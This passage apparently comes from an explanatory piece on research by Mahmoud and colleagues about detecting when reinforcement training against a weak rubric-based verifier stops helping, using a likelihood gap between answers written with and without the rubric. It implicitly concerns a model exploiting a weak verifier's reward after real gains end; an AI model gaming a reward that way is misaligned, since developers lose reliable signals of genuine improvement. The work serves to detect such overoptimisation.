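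A panel of advanced models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper warning sign. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would have been to write those answers from the question alone. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric's requirements through training. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's reward peaked, while the verifier's own reward gave no sign that training should stop. A developer can use the gap to tell when training against a weak verifier has stopped helping, but not to find what a rubric leaves out, because the gap is measured only against that rubric.
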